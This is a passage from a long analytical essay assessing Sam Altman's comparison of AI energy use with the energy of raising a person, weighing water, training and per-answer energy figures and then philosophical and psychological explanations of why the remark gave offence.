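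OpenAI's 800-acre complex in Abilene, Texas, is better evidence for Altman. According to the Texas Tribune, which Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, it has a closed-loop system that recirculates water instead of letting it evaporate. The first fill takes 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) from the city's supply. By comparison, Google's data centre in Iowa, the company's largest water user, used about that much every three days in 2024.

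A January 2026 report by Xylem, a water technology company, and the research firm Global Water Intelligence found that 56% of the world's data centres still use evaporative cooling in some form. The figure counts buildings, regardless of how much AI work they do, and the report doesn't specify whether OpenAI's are among them. The finding therefore doesn't refute what Altman said about his own company, but it does show that his statement couldn't apply to the industry as a whole.

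The same report contains a better argument against Altman. It projects that AI's water use will grow by about 30 trillion litres by 2050. Making chips, which requires extremely pure water, accounts for about 25 trillion of that, generating electricity for about 3 trillion, and everything else, including cooling, for only a trillion or two. If those projections are roughly right, most of the growth would happen even if Altman got rid of evaporative cooling everywhere, and critics who talk only about cooling towers are also overlooking its main source.

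The strongest argument on Altman's side is that AI accounts for a tiny share of total water use. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington (part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), told WIRED that he was no expert, "just some guy". His post *The AI water issue is fake* argued that a data centre needs careful planning, as a car factory does, but no boycott. Other writers with large followings had been linking to it for months, so Altman may have got the word "fake" from Masley. According to figures from the post quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), all American data centres together consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the country's consumption, and most of them were not doing AI work. That is four or five times the direct use in the study CalMatters cites, so Masley was presumably including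 water used by power plants, which makes his case stronger.

However, national averages don't reflect local water shortages. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centres are not causing a nationwide crisis but will be "a big problem" in places where water is already scarce. Kazi cites a Bloomberg investigation that found that about two-thirds of the American data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas with high water stress.

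Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the bottle-of-water study, took a similar view in an explainer for Fortune. He thought AI had not yet tangibly deprived anyone of essential water, but called the growth "definitely concerning". He later told CalMatters that annual totals miss part of the problem, because a town has to build its pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year, when data centres need the most cooling. His team estimated that American data centres could need up to 1.45 billion gallons a day of extra water capacity at those peaks.

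Closed loops like the one at Abilene would relieve much of that pressure, but they use more electricity because chillers and fans have to remove the heat instead of evaporating water. Altman called the worry about water fake and the worry about energy fair, but companies that follow his advice on water will use more energy.

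## Whether the energy comparison holds up in numbers

Altman left out the figures, but rough estimates suggest that training a large model takes far more energy than feeding a person to the age of twenty. Altman said the fair comparison was between the energy ChatGPT and a person each use to answer a question. On that measure, ChatGPT uses less for most written answers, but more for anything a person can answer in a few seconds. The result is much less clear for AI agents, which can use hundreds of times as much energy as a chat answer.

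### Training a model and raising a person

*Absurd Altman, Absent Aravind*, an issue of a weekly Hindustan Times newsletter about AI, worked out the comparison that many of Altman's critics had in mind. It assumed 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, which is about 2.3 kWh, or about 17,000 kWh over twenty years. It then used an outside estimate of 50 GWh for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By that estimate, training the model took as much energy as feeding about 3,000 people for twenty years.

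The division is correct, though children eat less than 2,000 kilocalories a day for much of that time. Dividing by the 50 gigajoules from the Slashdot joke instead would give about 3,600. The 50 GWh estimate for training GPT-4 is much less certain because OpenAI never published a figure, as the newsletter acknowledged.

The evidence is better for GPT-3, released in 2020. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists a published estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh; 1 MWh is 1,000 kWh) for training it, about as much energy as 76 human upbringings. The paper lists 433 MWh for BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size, or about 26 upbringings.

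All three models have since been superseded. The leading companies haven't disclosed the training energy for several recent models, so the best recent figures come from a non-profit laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) metered the chips used to develop the institute's Olmo 3 models and added estimates for the rest of the data centre. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The final training runs took 1.95 GWh, equivalent to about 115 upbringings. The whole project took about 12.3 GWh, or about 725 upbringings, with most of the extra energy going to experiments and failed runs.

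If big companies work in a similar way, 50 GWh could seriously underestimate the energy used to develop GPT-4. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final training runs accounted for only 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies. If the 50 GWh covers only the final run, and the same shares apply to energy, the total would be roughly 220 to 500 GWh, or 13,000 to 29,000 upbringings. Some of that research would also have helped later models, so attributing all of it to GPT-4 probably makes the total too high.

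In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimated that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. But developers now train small models on much more text than they used to. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, and its shared base took 315 MWh to train, about fourteen times what a human body uses in 25 years.

### One answer against one answer

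A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 0.34 Wh that Altman gave as the average energy per query would power one for about a minute. He published no method for that figure.

A person who takes five seconds to name the capital of Peru uses about 0.03 Wh of brain energy, less than a tenth of what ChatGPT uses to answer a query. Writing a careful reply for half an hour uses 10 Wh, about 30 times as much as ChatGPT.

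A brain needs a body to work, though, and a body that uses 2,000 kilocalories a day runs at an average of 97 watts. At that rate, a person uses ChatGPT's 0.34 Wh in 13 seconds. The five-second answer then takes 0.13 Wh, which is still less than ChatGPT's, but the half-hour reply takes 48 Wh, more than 140 times as much as ChatGPT's. The break-even point is 13 seconds if one counts the whole body and a minute if one counts only the brain.

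Most of the human energy use comes from the time it takes to think and write. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so someone who already knew exactly what to say could give a 250-word answer aloud in 75 seconds. Their brain would use about 0.42 Wh in that time, which is close to what the AI uses.

Altman's figure looks plausible. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes five for ordinary chat services that fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. One of the five is Altman's own, and three of the others were calculated from models of how such services run rather than measured. But even 0.99 Wh, the top of the database's range for a short chat answer, would only move the break-even point to about three minutes of brain time.

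If Altman was right that AI had caught up with humans in energy efficiency, it did so recently. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. The median prompt would therefore have used about 8 Wh in May 2024, enough to run a human brain for 24 minutes.

Olin-Ammentorp's comparison of energy per word supported Altman. Dividing the brain's power by the speed of speech gives about 6 joules a word, and twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used less. He also compared single operations, such as one signal crossing a synapse or one multiplication in a chip, and found that most of the 170 AI chips and systems he looked at were less efficient than the brain. Both results fit what ceoyoyo had guessed on Slashdot.

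### Long reasoning and agents

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that reports giving a figure for one "representative" query hide how much energy use varies with the query's length. That variation has become very large because many models now write a long chain of hidden reasoning before they answer, and agents call a model repeatedly to carry out whole tasks, such as fixing a program.

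The energy figures in the table below are the central estimates in Bahi's database. The last two columns show how long a human brain, at 20 watts, and a human body, at 97 watts, would take to use the same amount of energy.

| What the AI does | Energy | Runs a brain for | Runs a whole body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 13 seconds |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 4 minutes | 45 seconds |
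| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A programmer's day of coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days | 22 hours |

A programmer who works with AI agents all day uses nearly as much energy on them as the programmer gets from food. Agents use so much because the model must process the growing record of everything it has done at each step.

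Whether an agent uses less energy than a person depends on how long the task would have taken the person. If it would have taken a programmer eight hours, the agent's 150 Wh is about what the programmer's brain would use in that time (160 Wh) and well below what the whole body would use (775 Wh). If it would have taken an hour, the agent uses more than either.

The agent figures are also the weakest in the database, because they rest on the usage logs of two people, Simon Couch and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. The database's two estimates for a coding session are 41 and 600 Wh. Much of the uncertainty comes from the energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed, which no company discloses. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, objected that most discussion of AI's footprint was about a "median query" and looked at a coding session instead. Hausfather,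 in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, found the small per-query numbers hard to reconcile with the industry's very large total.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, directly measured the energy chips used while running 86 versions of open models on seven sets of test questions. One set came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Among set-ups that got at least 80% of the AIME questions right, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh. The most efficient of these set-ups ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

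AIME contestants get three hours for fifteen questions. A contestant who solved all fifteen would use about 4 Wh of brain energy per correct answer, or 19 Wh for the whole body. One who solved five would use three times as much per correct answer. Yang and Armour left out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building, which at Google brings the total to about 1.7 times the energy of the chips. With that included, gpt-oss-120b would still use less energy per correct answer than the perfect contestant's brain, and the least efficient set-up would use more than the perfect contestant's whole body.

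The extra energy doesn't always produce a better answer. In the same tests, switching on a model's thinking mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average, and in 8 of 44 comparisons the score went down. Some of those models reached the limit on answer length, so the test may have slightly underrated them. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) similarly reports that in software work, more complex arrangements of agents generally used more energy but rarely performed correspondingly better.

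### One model and many users

Raising 3,000 people takes a lot of food, but 3,000 people couldn't answer all the messages ChatGPT does. OpenAI reported a billion messages a day in December 2024, so each person would have to answer about four a second, day and night.

If a single model that took 50 GWh to train answered a billion messages a day for a year, its training would add about 0.14 Wh to each message, or about 0.05 Wh at 2.5 billion messages a day. Answering a billion messages a day at 0.34 Wh each takes about 124 GWh a year, more than twice the energy used to train the model. Even with the 500 GWh figure, which includes all the research, the total would be only about 1.7 Wh per message, the energy a brain uses in five minutes.

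A person's training can be spread over their working life in the same way. If they work 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 17,000 kWh of food from their first twenty years adds about 210 Wh to each working hour, more than twice what the body uses while working. The half-hour reply then takes about 154 Wh, against 0.48 Wh for ChatGPT with its training included, and ChatGPT's advantage grows from about 140 times to more than 300. For the five-second answer, the person and ChatGPT use nearly the same amount of energy.

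Counting training on both sides would have helped Altman's case, at least for long answers, because the energy used to train a model is spread over far more answers than a person can give, so leaving it out didn't skew the comparison in his favor. Counting it would also have meant treating a whole childhood as preparation for work, which many people found offensive.

The Hindustan Times objected that a model is obsolete within a year, while a person's skills last for decades. The objection is fair but doesn't change the result much. Training a new model every year for 40 years, at 50 GWh each, would take as much energy as raising about 118,000 people, far fewer than the more than 100 million weekly users ChatGPT had in India alone.

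Serving many people at once also reduces the energy needed for each answer. To write each token (a word or part of one), a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes a lot of energy. If the chip processes dozens of users' requests together, one fetch serves them all. Olin-Ammentorp argues that AI can match the brain's efficiency only when requests are processed together in this way.

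Yang and Armour also tried running models on an eight-chip server for one request at a time. On average, each token took 6.6 times as much energy as when the server was busy. The models used about 10 to 33 joules a token, or 20 to 66 joules a word at Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens per word. A brain uses about 6 joules a word, so a large model that served only one person would be much less efficient than that person's brain. A smaller machine would waste less energy, but Altman was talking about the efficiency of a busy data centre with millions of customers.

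### The study of writing and illustrating

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024), Tomlinson, Black and colleagues found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas than people per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

The AI estimate spread the emissions from training over a month of queries and added the emissions from answering one. ChatGPT came to about 2.2 grams of CO2e per query (CO2e combines all greenhouse gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide). Training accounted for 1.84 grams of that, because the estimate assumed monthly retraining and only 10 million queries a day. With a billion queries a day, training would add only about 0.02 grams per query.

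The estimate for human writers uses a speed of 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine had attributed to Mark Twain. At that speed, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. The page is then assigned 50 minutes' worth of an average resident's yearly emissions, or about 1,400 grams for an American and 180 for an Indian. The estimate for illustrators divides a typical fee of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours of work.

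The paper's figures don't quite produce its ratios. Dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640, but the ratio given in the paper for ChatGPT's advantage over an American writer is 1,100 times. Perhaps the calculation assumed that one query yields more than a page. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Which emissions the study attributes to the writer matters much more. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, Stefan Pauliuk called this the study's largest flaw. A person's yearly emissions include holidays, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He also pointed out that people generate several AI drafts and keep one, whereas the study's figure for human writing speed already allows for revision. The study counted the AI chips but left out much of the equipment and buildings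 around them.

Pauliuk criticized the method but still expected AI to use much less energy per page, and he seems to have been right if only food energy is counted for the human. Fifty minutes of writing takes about 17 Wh for the brain and 81 Wh for the whole body. Ten short ChatGPT drafts would take 3.4 Wh. Ten drafts from a reasoning model would take 47 Wh, which is more than the brain uses but less than the whole body uses.

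The study's own figures give good reason to distrust its headline ratios, which leave out the emissions of the person using the AI. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that an American who spends a minute typing a prompt and a few seconds waiting accounts for 30 grams of emissions, about fifteen times as much as the AI. Adding those 30 grams to the AI's 2.2 cuts its advantage over an American writer to about 44 times. If the person spends ten minutes writing the prompt and checking and correcting the page, the advantage falls to about five times.

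For software, however, *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI was likely to emit about ten times as much CO2 as people doing comparable programming by hand. Programming often involves many more calls to the model than writing a page, so this result and the contrary one for writing could both be right.

### What to count on each side

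Pauliuk's objection also applies to the Hindustan Times' calculation, but in the other direction. The newsletter counted only food, which is a small part of the energy behind a modern upbringing. Food energy and electricity aren't directly comparable either. A gas or coal plant burns two or three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, and farming, transport and cooking use energy that isn't included in the calorie count.

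Emissions give a rough idea of how much the comparison changes when more than food is counted. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the average American is responsible for about 15 tonnes of CO2e a year and the average Indian for 1.9, while training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes. Over twenty years, the American's total is 300 tonnes and the Indian's is 38. By this measure, training GPT-3 equals fewer than two American upbringings or about 15 Indian ones, compared with 76 when only food is counted. If the electricity used to train GPT-4 was about as carbon-intensive as GPT-3's, the GPT-4 figure falls from 3,000 upbringings, counting only food, to about 70 American ones.

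None of these figures is the true one, because each depends on what is counted. With correct arithmetic, someone can make AI look wasteful by counting only a person's food but all of a company's failed experiments, or frugal by counting the person's flights and heating but only the model's final training run.

The hundred billion ancestors Altman cited are an extreme case. If each had eaten 2,000 kilocalories a day for twenty years, the total would be about 1.7 million terawatt-hours, roughly 4,000 years of electricity for the world's data centres at the 2024 rate. But as Tyson pointed out, that energy should be counted for AI too. Another reason to do so is that companies train their models on what people have written.

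Olin-Ammentorp notes that people don't have separate phases for training and answering, because they learn while they work. A student who spends half an hour writing an essay also becomes a slightly better writer, but the energy comparison leaves out that improvement.

### Whether an AI answer saves energy

The numbers support dgatwood's point on Slashdot that the energy people use is "a committed cost". A brain uses almost as much power at rest as at work, so when ChatGPT writes a page in someone's place, its energy use adds to the person's instead of replacing it.

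AI can still save energy if it lets people switch something off. The 75-watt laptop in Tomlinson and colleagues' study uses about 62 Wh in the 50 minutes it takes to write a page, about as much as 180 short ChatGPT answers. If the writer gets the page from an AI in two minutes and closes the laptop, this saves much more energy than the AI uses. If the writer starts on another page instead, the laptop uses as much energy as before and the AI's use is added to it, though the extra pages may be well worth having.

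The comparison also depends on what the AI replaces. Tomlinson told his university, UC Irvine (2023), that AI is "a train wreck" next to a word processor, but argued that it should be compared with a human collaborator. That is reasonable when someone would otherwise have hired or asked a person, but often they would have used a search engine or a spell checker.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) used a model of the economy and the climate to estimate AI's net effect worldwide. It projects that AI will add to emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. Projections like this depend heavily on guesses about growth and about how clean AI's electricity becomes, but they do cover the total effect.

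Ordinary chat adds very little to that total. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day need about 14 megawatts of continuous power, about as much as the bodies of 146,000 people use. Agents could add far more. If a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, on top of twenty short chats, the computing would need about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power projected for all the world's data centres in 2026. This scenario is only an illustration, and efficiency may improve a great deal before use approaches that level.

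Altman's narrow claim holds up. By February 2026, AI used no more energy than a person to produce a chat answer that would take the person more than a minute or so, and he hardly needed to qualify the claim with "probably". His objection to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question also holds up. But the efficiency he claimed reduces energy use only when people do less of something else.

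## Why describing people as an energy cost gave offence

Most of the people Altman offended objected to the comparison between people and AI, not to his claim about the energy per answer, which was roughly right. Matteo Wong's essay in The Atlantic, which Kritik Bakış reprinted on 27 February, is the fullest statement of that objection. Wong briefly points out that a brain uses much less energy than an AI model on simple queries, which is true of questions a person can answer in less than a minute. It mattered more to him that Altman "thought to compare chatbots to humans at all".

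### Wong's argument

Wong argues that the comparison suggests Altman sees people and machines "on equal terms". He doesn't think Altman misspoke, because Altman said much the same to Forbes India and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently made a similar comparison. He therefore calls the comparison "a common, calculated position within the AI industry". He finds this alarming whether the companies believe their products are comparable to humans or think that saying so is good marketing.

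This goes too far, as does Stoller's line about the spreadsheet and the baby. An airline can work out how much fuel it takes to carry a passenger or a suitcase, and nobody concludes that it values the two equally. If CNBC's account of the interview is right, the comparison wasn't even Altman's idea.

Altman's choice of words gives Wong better evidence. He talked about people in the language used for models, saying that they are trained, that they answer an "inference query", and that evolution worked "to produce you". Many readers took him to be claiming that people and models are equal. In July 2026 TechRadar called the remark a "staunch defense" in a headline and wrote that Altman "equates human intelligence with machine intelligence". Even that is a claim about ability, and people can consider two workers equally good at a job without thinking that their ability is what makes their lives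 matter.

Wong is probably right that this way of talking is common in the industry. *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, an older magazine profile, called Altman "tone-deaf" for using the phrase "median human", which many people in technology use. He had described artificial general intelligence as the equivalent of a median human "that you could hire as a co-worker". But if Altman has long talked like this, the remark looks more habitual than calculated. The Forbes India interview shows that he had the argument ready, but it doesn't show that he had worked out its effect.

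Wong also mentions that Anthropic is studying whether its chatbot, Claude, is conscious or can feel distress, and that it lets Claude end abusive conversations. This is weak evidence about Altman. A company can worry about its chatbot suffering without giving people less consideration. Altman made no claim about what ChatGPT feels, and someone could regard people as costs while regarding chatbots as mere tools.

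Altman may simply think that AI and people use comparable amounts of energy per answer, which they do. The choice between sincere belief and marketing leaves out this possibility. Wong fears that someone who believes he is building "perhaps even a god" could come to treat people and the planet as collateral damage. Altman said in the same interview that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was only a few years away. That belief may be a good reason to worry about him, but he could hold it without comparing a child's food with a chatbot's electricity.

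The suspicion of marketing is more plausible. OpenAI was raising money, and investors want to know whether AI can answer questions more cheaply than people can. Wong asked OpenAI about the remark and got no reply. The Atlantic also had a commercial interest, since its business side has a corporate partnership with OpenAI. Wong disclosed the partnership in his essay, and it doesn't seem to have softened his criticism.

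Wong's last objection was that to "train a human" is "to live a life", which means struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering about "in search of wonder and beauty". Altman had described the same twenty years in terms of the resources they took and the result. The blog One Foot Tsunami had made nearly the same point in one sentence four days earlier. Someone who accepts every figure Altman could have cited, and believes he meant no harm, can still think he left out most of what a childhood is for.

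### The case for Altman

Altman compared the energy used to produce answers, not the worth of whoever produces them. The comparison he called fair left out childhood. On a generous reading, his mention of twenty years and a hundred billion ancestors is almost a compliment, because it shows how much goes into a human answer.

People often calculate what other people cost. Parents work out the cost of raising a child, and health services the cost of training a doctor. Tomlinson and colleagues made a similar calculation for carbon, working out a writer's emissions per page. Stefan Pauliuk criticised their accounting but did not accuse them of insulting writers.

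So counting alone can't explain the offence. Altman's phrase "train a human" also makes the whole person the product of the training. The word "train" isn't enough to offend by itself, since people trained doctors and athletes long before anyone trained a neural network, but a doctor is already a person before the training and is still one after retiring. The verb also sounded technical because it came just after "inference query".

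He also said that people eat for twenty years "before you get smart", as if everything before that were preparation. Parents usually pay for shoes and school trips for the child's sake, whereas Altman counted the food as part of the energy needed to get answers.

Altman's job also contributed to the offence, because his company earns more if customers come to see a chatbot as a good substitute for a person. A nutritionist could have made the same point about twenty years of food without offending anyone. Some people, including at least one Slashdot user, heard the remark as a threat to their jobs. It is unknown how many others shared that fear, but it would make a harmless calculation sound like a warning of redundancies.

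### Price and dignity

Philosophers and psychologists had tried to explain this kind of offence long before ChatGPT. Three of their ideas fit parts of the reaction to Altman, but these writers were discussing other things, so applying their ideas here is interpretation.

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), imagined an ideal community of rational beings in which "everything has either a price or a dignity". An equivalent can replace a thing that has a price, but a thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant connected this distinction with his rule that we must never treat humanity "merely as means", but always also as an end. The rule allows us to hire a plumber, because we can use somebody's skill while still respecting the person.

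Altman's comparison may not put a price on people in the sense Kant would have condemned. Kant wrote that "skill and industry in labor have a market price", and he thought wit and a lively imagination had a price too, one that depends on taste instead of need. He thought dignity belonged to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality, and his examples were keeping promises and being kind on principle. Answering a question is skilled work, and if someone can get an equally good answer from a person or from ChatGPT, either answer can replace the other. The comparison Altman called fair is therefore about something Kant thought had a price.

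Altman's sentence about twenty years of food is harder to defend in Kant's terms, because it describes energy that goes into making a person. Even so, the energy someone has used isn't a price in Kant's sense unless somebody offers a substitute for the person. Nobody who reads that a teenager needs 2,500 kilocalories a day takes it as an offer to replace the teenager. Altman never offered a replacement either, but two sentences later he compared the person with ChatGPT and said ChatGPT had probably caught up.

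Kant's view of dignity gives little support to Wong, who ended by calling it sad to put AI tools "on the same plane as organic life". Kant based dignity on the capacity to act on moral laws that one gives oneself, and thought every rational being had dignity, human or not. To deny on Kant's grounds that a chatbot has dignity, one has to show that it lacks that capacity, and Wong's observation that it doesn't eat or drink doesn't show this.

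Scholars also disagree about what Kant meant and how much the modern idea of dignity owes to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry describes Oliver Sensen's argument that Kant didn't base respect for others on an inner value people have. It also describes Stephen Darwall's view that the link between dignity and rights came from Samuel Pufendorf, a lawyer who wrote a century before Kant. Pufendorf thought that whenever people speak to each other, they treat each other as responsible beings with a certain standing. He observed in 1672 that "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself" is usually the last reply to someone arrogant enough to ignore that standing.

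Much of the anger at Altman sounds like that reply, with a machine in place of the dog. If Pufendorf explains this anger better, people were objecting to how Altman spoke about them, not to how he measured their value, and the words "to produce you" addressed them directly. That would also explain why the anger didn't subside when defenders pointed out that the sums were correct.

Religious writers were making similar arguments about AI companies in general. TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford, quotes Pope Leo XIV's warning about extremely rich people who invest in AI while "totally ignoring the value of human beings and of humanity". WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* is about his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, subtitled *On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*.

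Religion News Service's *AI needs to be trained on a theology of human dignity* (2026) came out on 5 February, two weeks before Altman's remark. It was about his admission that he lost sleep over which texts should teach ChatGPT morals, and it described basing AI's principles on "the moral view of the whole world" as incoherent and dangerous. So at least some religious critics were already worried about how Altman's company understood human dignity.

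### People described as machines

In *Dehumanization*, a 2006 review of psychology research, Haslam argued that people deny others' full humanity in two ways. The first is to deny them what separates people from animals, such as self-control, refinement and higher thinking, and so to see them as beasts, as racist propaganda often does. The second, which he called mechanistic, is to deny them what people think of as human nature: warmth, emotion, curiosity, depth and a will of their own. They are then seen as interchangeable objects or robots.

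Haslam thought mechanistic dehumanisation was common in everyday life and didn't require hatred. It usually involves indifference, whereas comparing people to animals involves disgust. He found the clearest examples in medicine and technology. He also mentioned critics who thought even describing the mind as a computer was dehumanising, because computers lack our flexibility, emotions and capriciousness.

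He had some experimental support for separating the two forms. In three studies, people rated how far various personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. The two ratings were either unrelated or tended to go in opposite directions. In another study, he and Stephen Loughnan tested which words people associated with different social groups. People linked artists with animals and with traits of human nature, and businesspeople with robots and with traits unique to humans.

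This fits Altman's wording quite closely. The only quality he said a person acquires in twenty years is being "smart", which is on the list of traits that separate us from animals. He didn't mention affection, play or anything else on the list of traits that separate us from machines, and someone describing a person as a robot would leave out the same traits.

But any account of energy leaves out love, just as a doctor's growth chart does, and that isn't the same as denying it. Altman also said that people had learned to escape predators and "figure out science", which credits them with curiosity and a will of their own. Haslam's idea therefore explains why the remark sounded cold better than it shows what Altman thinks of people. It also doesn't cover every complaint, since the Slashdot user who told the others "You're livestock" was accusing Altman of seeing them as animals.

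Another of Haslam's findings may help explain why people took Altman's remark personally. In three studies, students rated themselves as having more of the traits of human nature than the average student, apparently because they saw themselves as deeper. If that is typical, people may tolerate a mechanical description of humans in general but dislike one of themselves, and Altman began with "a human" but ended with "you".

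Some of the critics who accused Altman of dehumanizing people also dehumanized him. "More Robotic Than the Robots", a post at One Foot Tsunami, doubted that ChatGPT could come up with "an argument this inhuman". People who already associate businesspeople with robots would easily think of that insult, and perhaps easily believe it.

### Comparisons that people refuse to make

The complaints about price and about machines both depend on Altman having said something false or demeaning about people. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argued in *Taboo Trade-offs* that a comparison can offend people even if nothing in it is false, because some comparisons damage the thing compared ("to compare is to destroy"). For example, someone who can say how much money a friendship is worth shows that he isn't much of a friend, whatever figure he gives.

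They defined a taboo trade-off as an explicit comparison or exchange that violates people's deep intuitions about certain relationships. That definition alone is nearly circular, because violating those intuitions is much the same as causing offence. To predict which comparisons will offend, they used Alan Fiske's theory that people organise their dealings with each other in four ways. In communal sharing, as in a close family, nobody keeps track of who gives what. In authority ranking, people defer to those above them. In equality matching, they take turns or return favours, as in a car pool. In market pricing, they use ratios, such as prices, wages and rates of return.

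Each way of relating suits some situations, and Fiske and Tetlock expected trouble when people use the rules of one where another applies. They thought the worst reactions come when someone applies market pricing to a communal relationship. They imagined a mother who will nurse her sick child only if the child signs a contract to pay her $30 an hour at the age of 21, with time and a half for overtime and interest compounded daily. Her demand would be just as cruel at a lower price.

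Altman didn't mention money when he talked about raising people, but in this theory market pricing covers any reckoning by ratios, including energy per answer. Most people think of raising a child as communal, something families do without keeping accounts. Altman applied a measure of efficiency to it and included the food a person eats. That would explain why so many people were offended without being able to point to a false statement.

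The theory also helps explain why parents can add up what a child costs without giving offence. Fiske and Tetlock noted that people keep different kinds of dealing separate. Parents treat a household budget like shopping and keep it apart from family life. When a new case could fit more than one kind, they wrote, people argue by comparing it with familiar cases, as they did with Altman's remark. The Slashdot user who worked out how long a hamburger could power an AI chip treated the remark as engineering, while the one who joked about saving on a daughter's piano lessons treated it as a bill for raising a child.

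*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested how people react to such trade-offs. In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five ordinary transactions, such as paying a cleaner or buying a house, and nine that most people think shouldn't be for sale, including votes, body parts and the right to adopt orphans. The researchers scored moral outrage from roughly 1 to 7 by combining the students' anger, how harshly they judged people who would allow the deals, and how willing they were to punish them. The average was 2.68 for the ordinary transactions and 4.48 for the others.

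The exception was libertarians, who were barely annoyed by the sale of votes or adoption rights, though there were only 12 of them. If people who are used to thinking in prices don't feel this kind of outrage, Altman may not have expected it. This is speculation, but it fits the profile's complaint that he was tone-deaf better than Wong's charge that he was calculating.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In some versions Robert could save either Johnny or another sick boy. In others he could either save Johnny or spend $1 million on the hospital's other needs, such as equipment and salaries. The researchers also varied whether he decided quickly or agonised over it, and what he chose.

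The average outrage was 5.41 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he spent it on Johnny. When he had to choose between two boys, it was about 3.8 whichever he saved. Thinking for a long time lowered the outrage from 4.37 to 3.18 when he was choosing between the boys, but raised it from 3.23 to 4.48 when he was weighing a child against money, because people blamed him for having to think about it.

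Altman's remark differs greatly from Robert's decision. Altman wasn't deciding whether anyone lived, weighing people against money, or recommending ChatGPT instead of children. The experiments show that weighing sacred things against ordinary ones can make people angry, but they don't show that comparing two amounts of energy is enough. The effect of long deliberation may be relevant, since Altman spent far more words on what it takes "to train a human" than his argument needed, though he was only talking and not making a choice as Robert was.

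Tetlock and colleagues also found that people who had just considered a taboo trade-off became keener to defend what it threatened. They asked liberal and conservative students whether they would help a campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Those who had read the list of transactions first averaged 5.68 and 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.35 and 4.48 for those who answered before reading it. Wong's closing lines about wonder and beauty could be a response of this kind, or he could just be saying what he values because someone has left it out.

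An experiment could test some of these explanations against each other. Researchers could show one group the original remark, another a version with "raise a child" instead of "train a human", and a third a version that doesn't mention ChatGPT. If changing the verb removed most of the offence, that would favour Haslam's account. If leaving out ChatGPT removed most of it, that would favour Kant's idea of a substitute. If people stayed angry at every version that counted the food, that would favour Fiske and Tetlock.

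### Why Amodei's analogy drew less anger

Amodei's analogy is the closest thing to such an experiment, though a very imperfect one. The interview that matches Wong's description was with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Fortune (2026) dates it to 13 February, a week before Altman spoke in New Delhi. Like Altman, Amodei compared AI with human learning and evolution. Wong objected to the comparison, but it caused far less backlash than Altman's.

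*Dario Amodei*, a transcript published by Patel, is about how models learn. Patel raised the objection, which he associated with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that AI shouldn't need so much data and so many specially built practice tasks if it really learned as people do. Amodei agreed that this was a puzzle, because companies train models on trillions of tokens and no person ever sees trillions of words.

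Amodei answered that people don't start from nothing. Evolution has given a newborn a brain whose regions are already connected to its senses and muscles, while a language model starts as random numbers. So pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, has to provide some of what evolution gave us. Amodei placed it "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution", and said the stages of a model's learning don't match the human ones exactly.

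Altman and Amodei were both saying that a person's abilities rest on a very long history. Amodei treated that history as a head start that explains why machines need so much more text than people do, so his comparison presented people as the better learners. It was unlikely to insult people because he was explaining why his own product learns so slowly. Altman counted the same history as energy used, and said that machines had probably caught up.

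Amodei also had no need to describe anyone's childhood as a means to something, because he was using what we know about people to understand machines, whereas Altman used the vocabulary of machines to describe people. This difference seems to matter a great deal, although Wong treats the two analogies as examples of the same attitude. He's right that both men find it natural to compare people with models.

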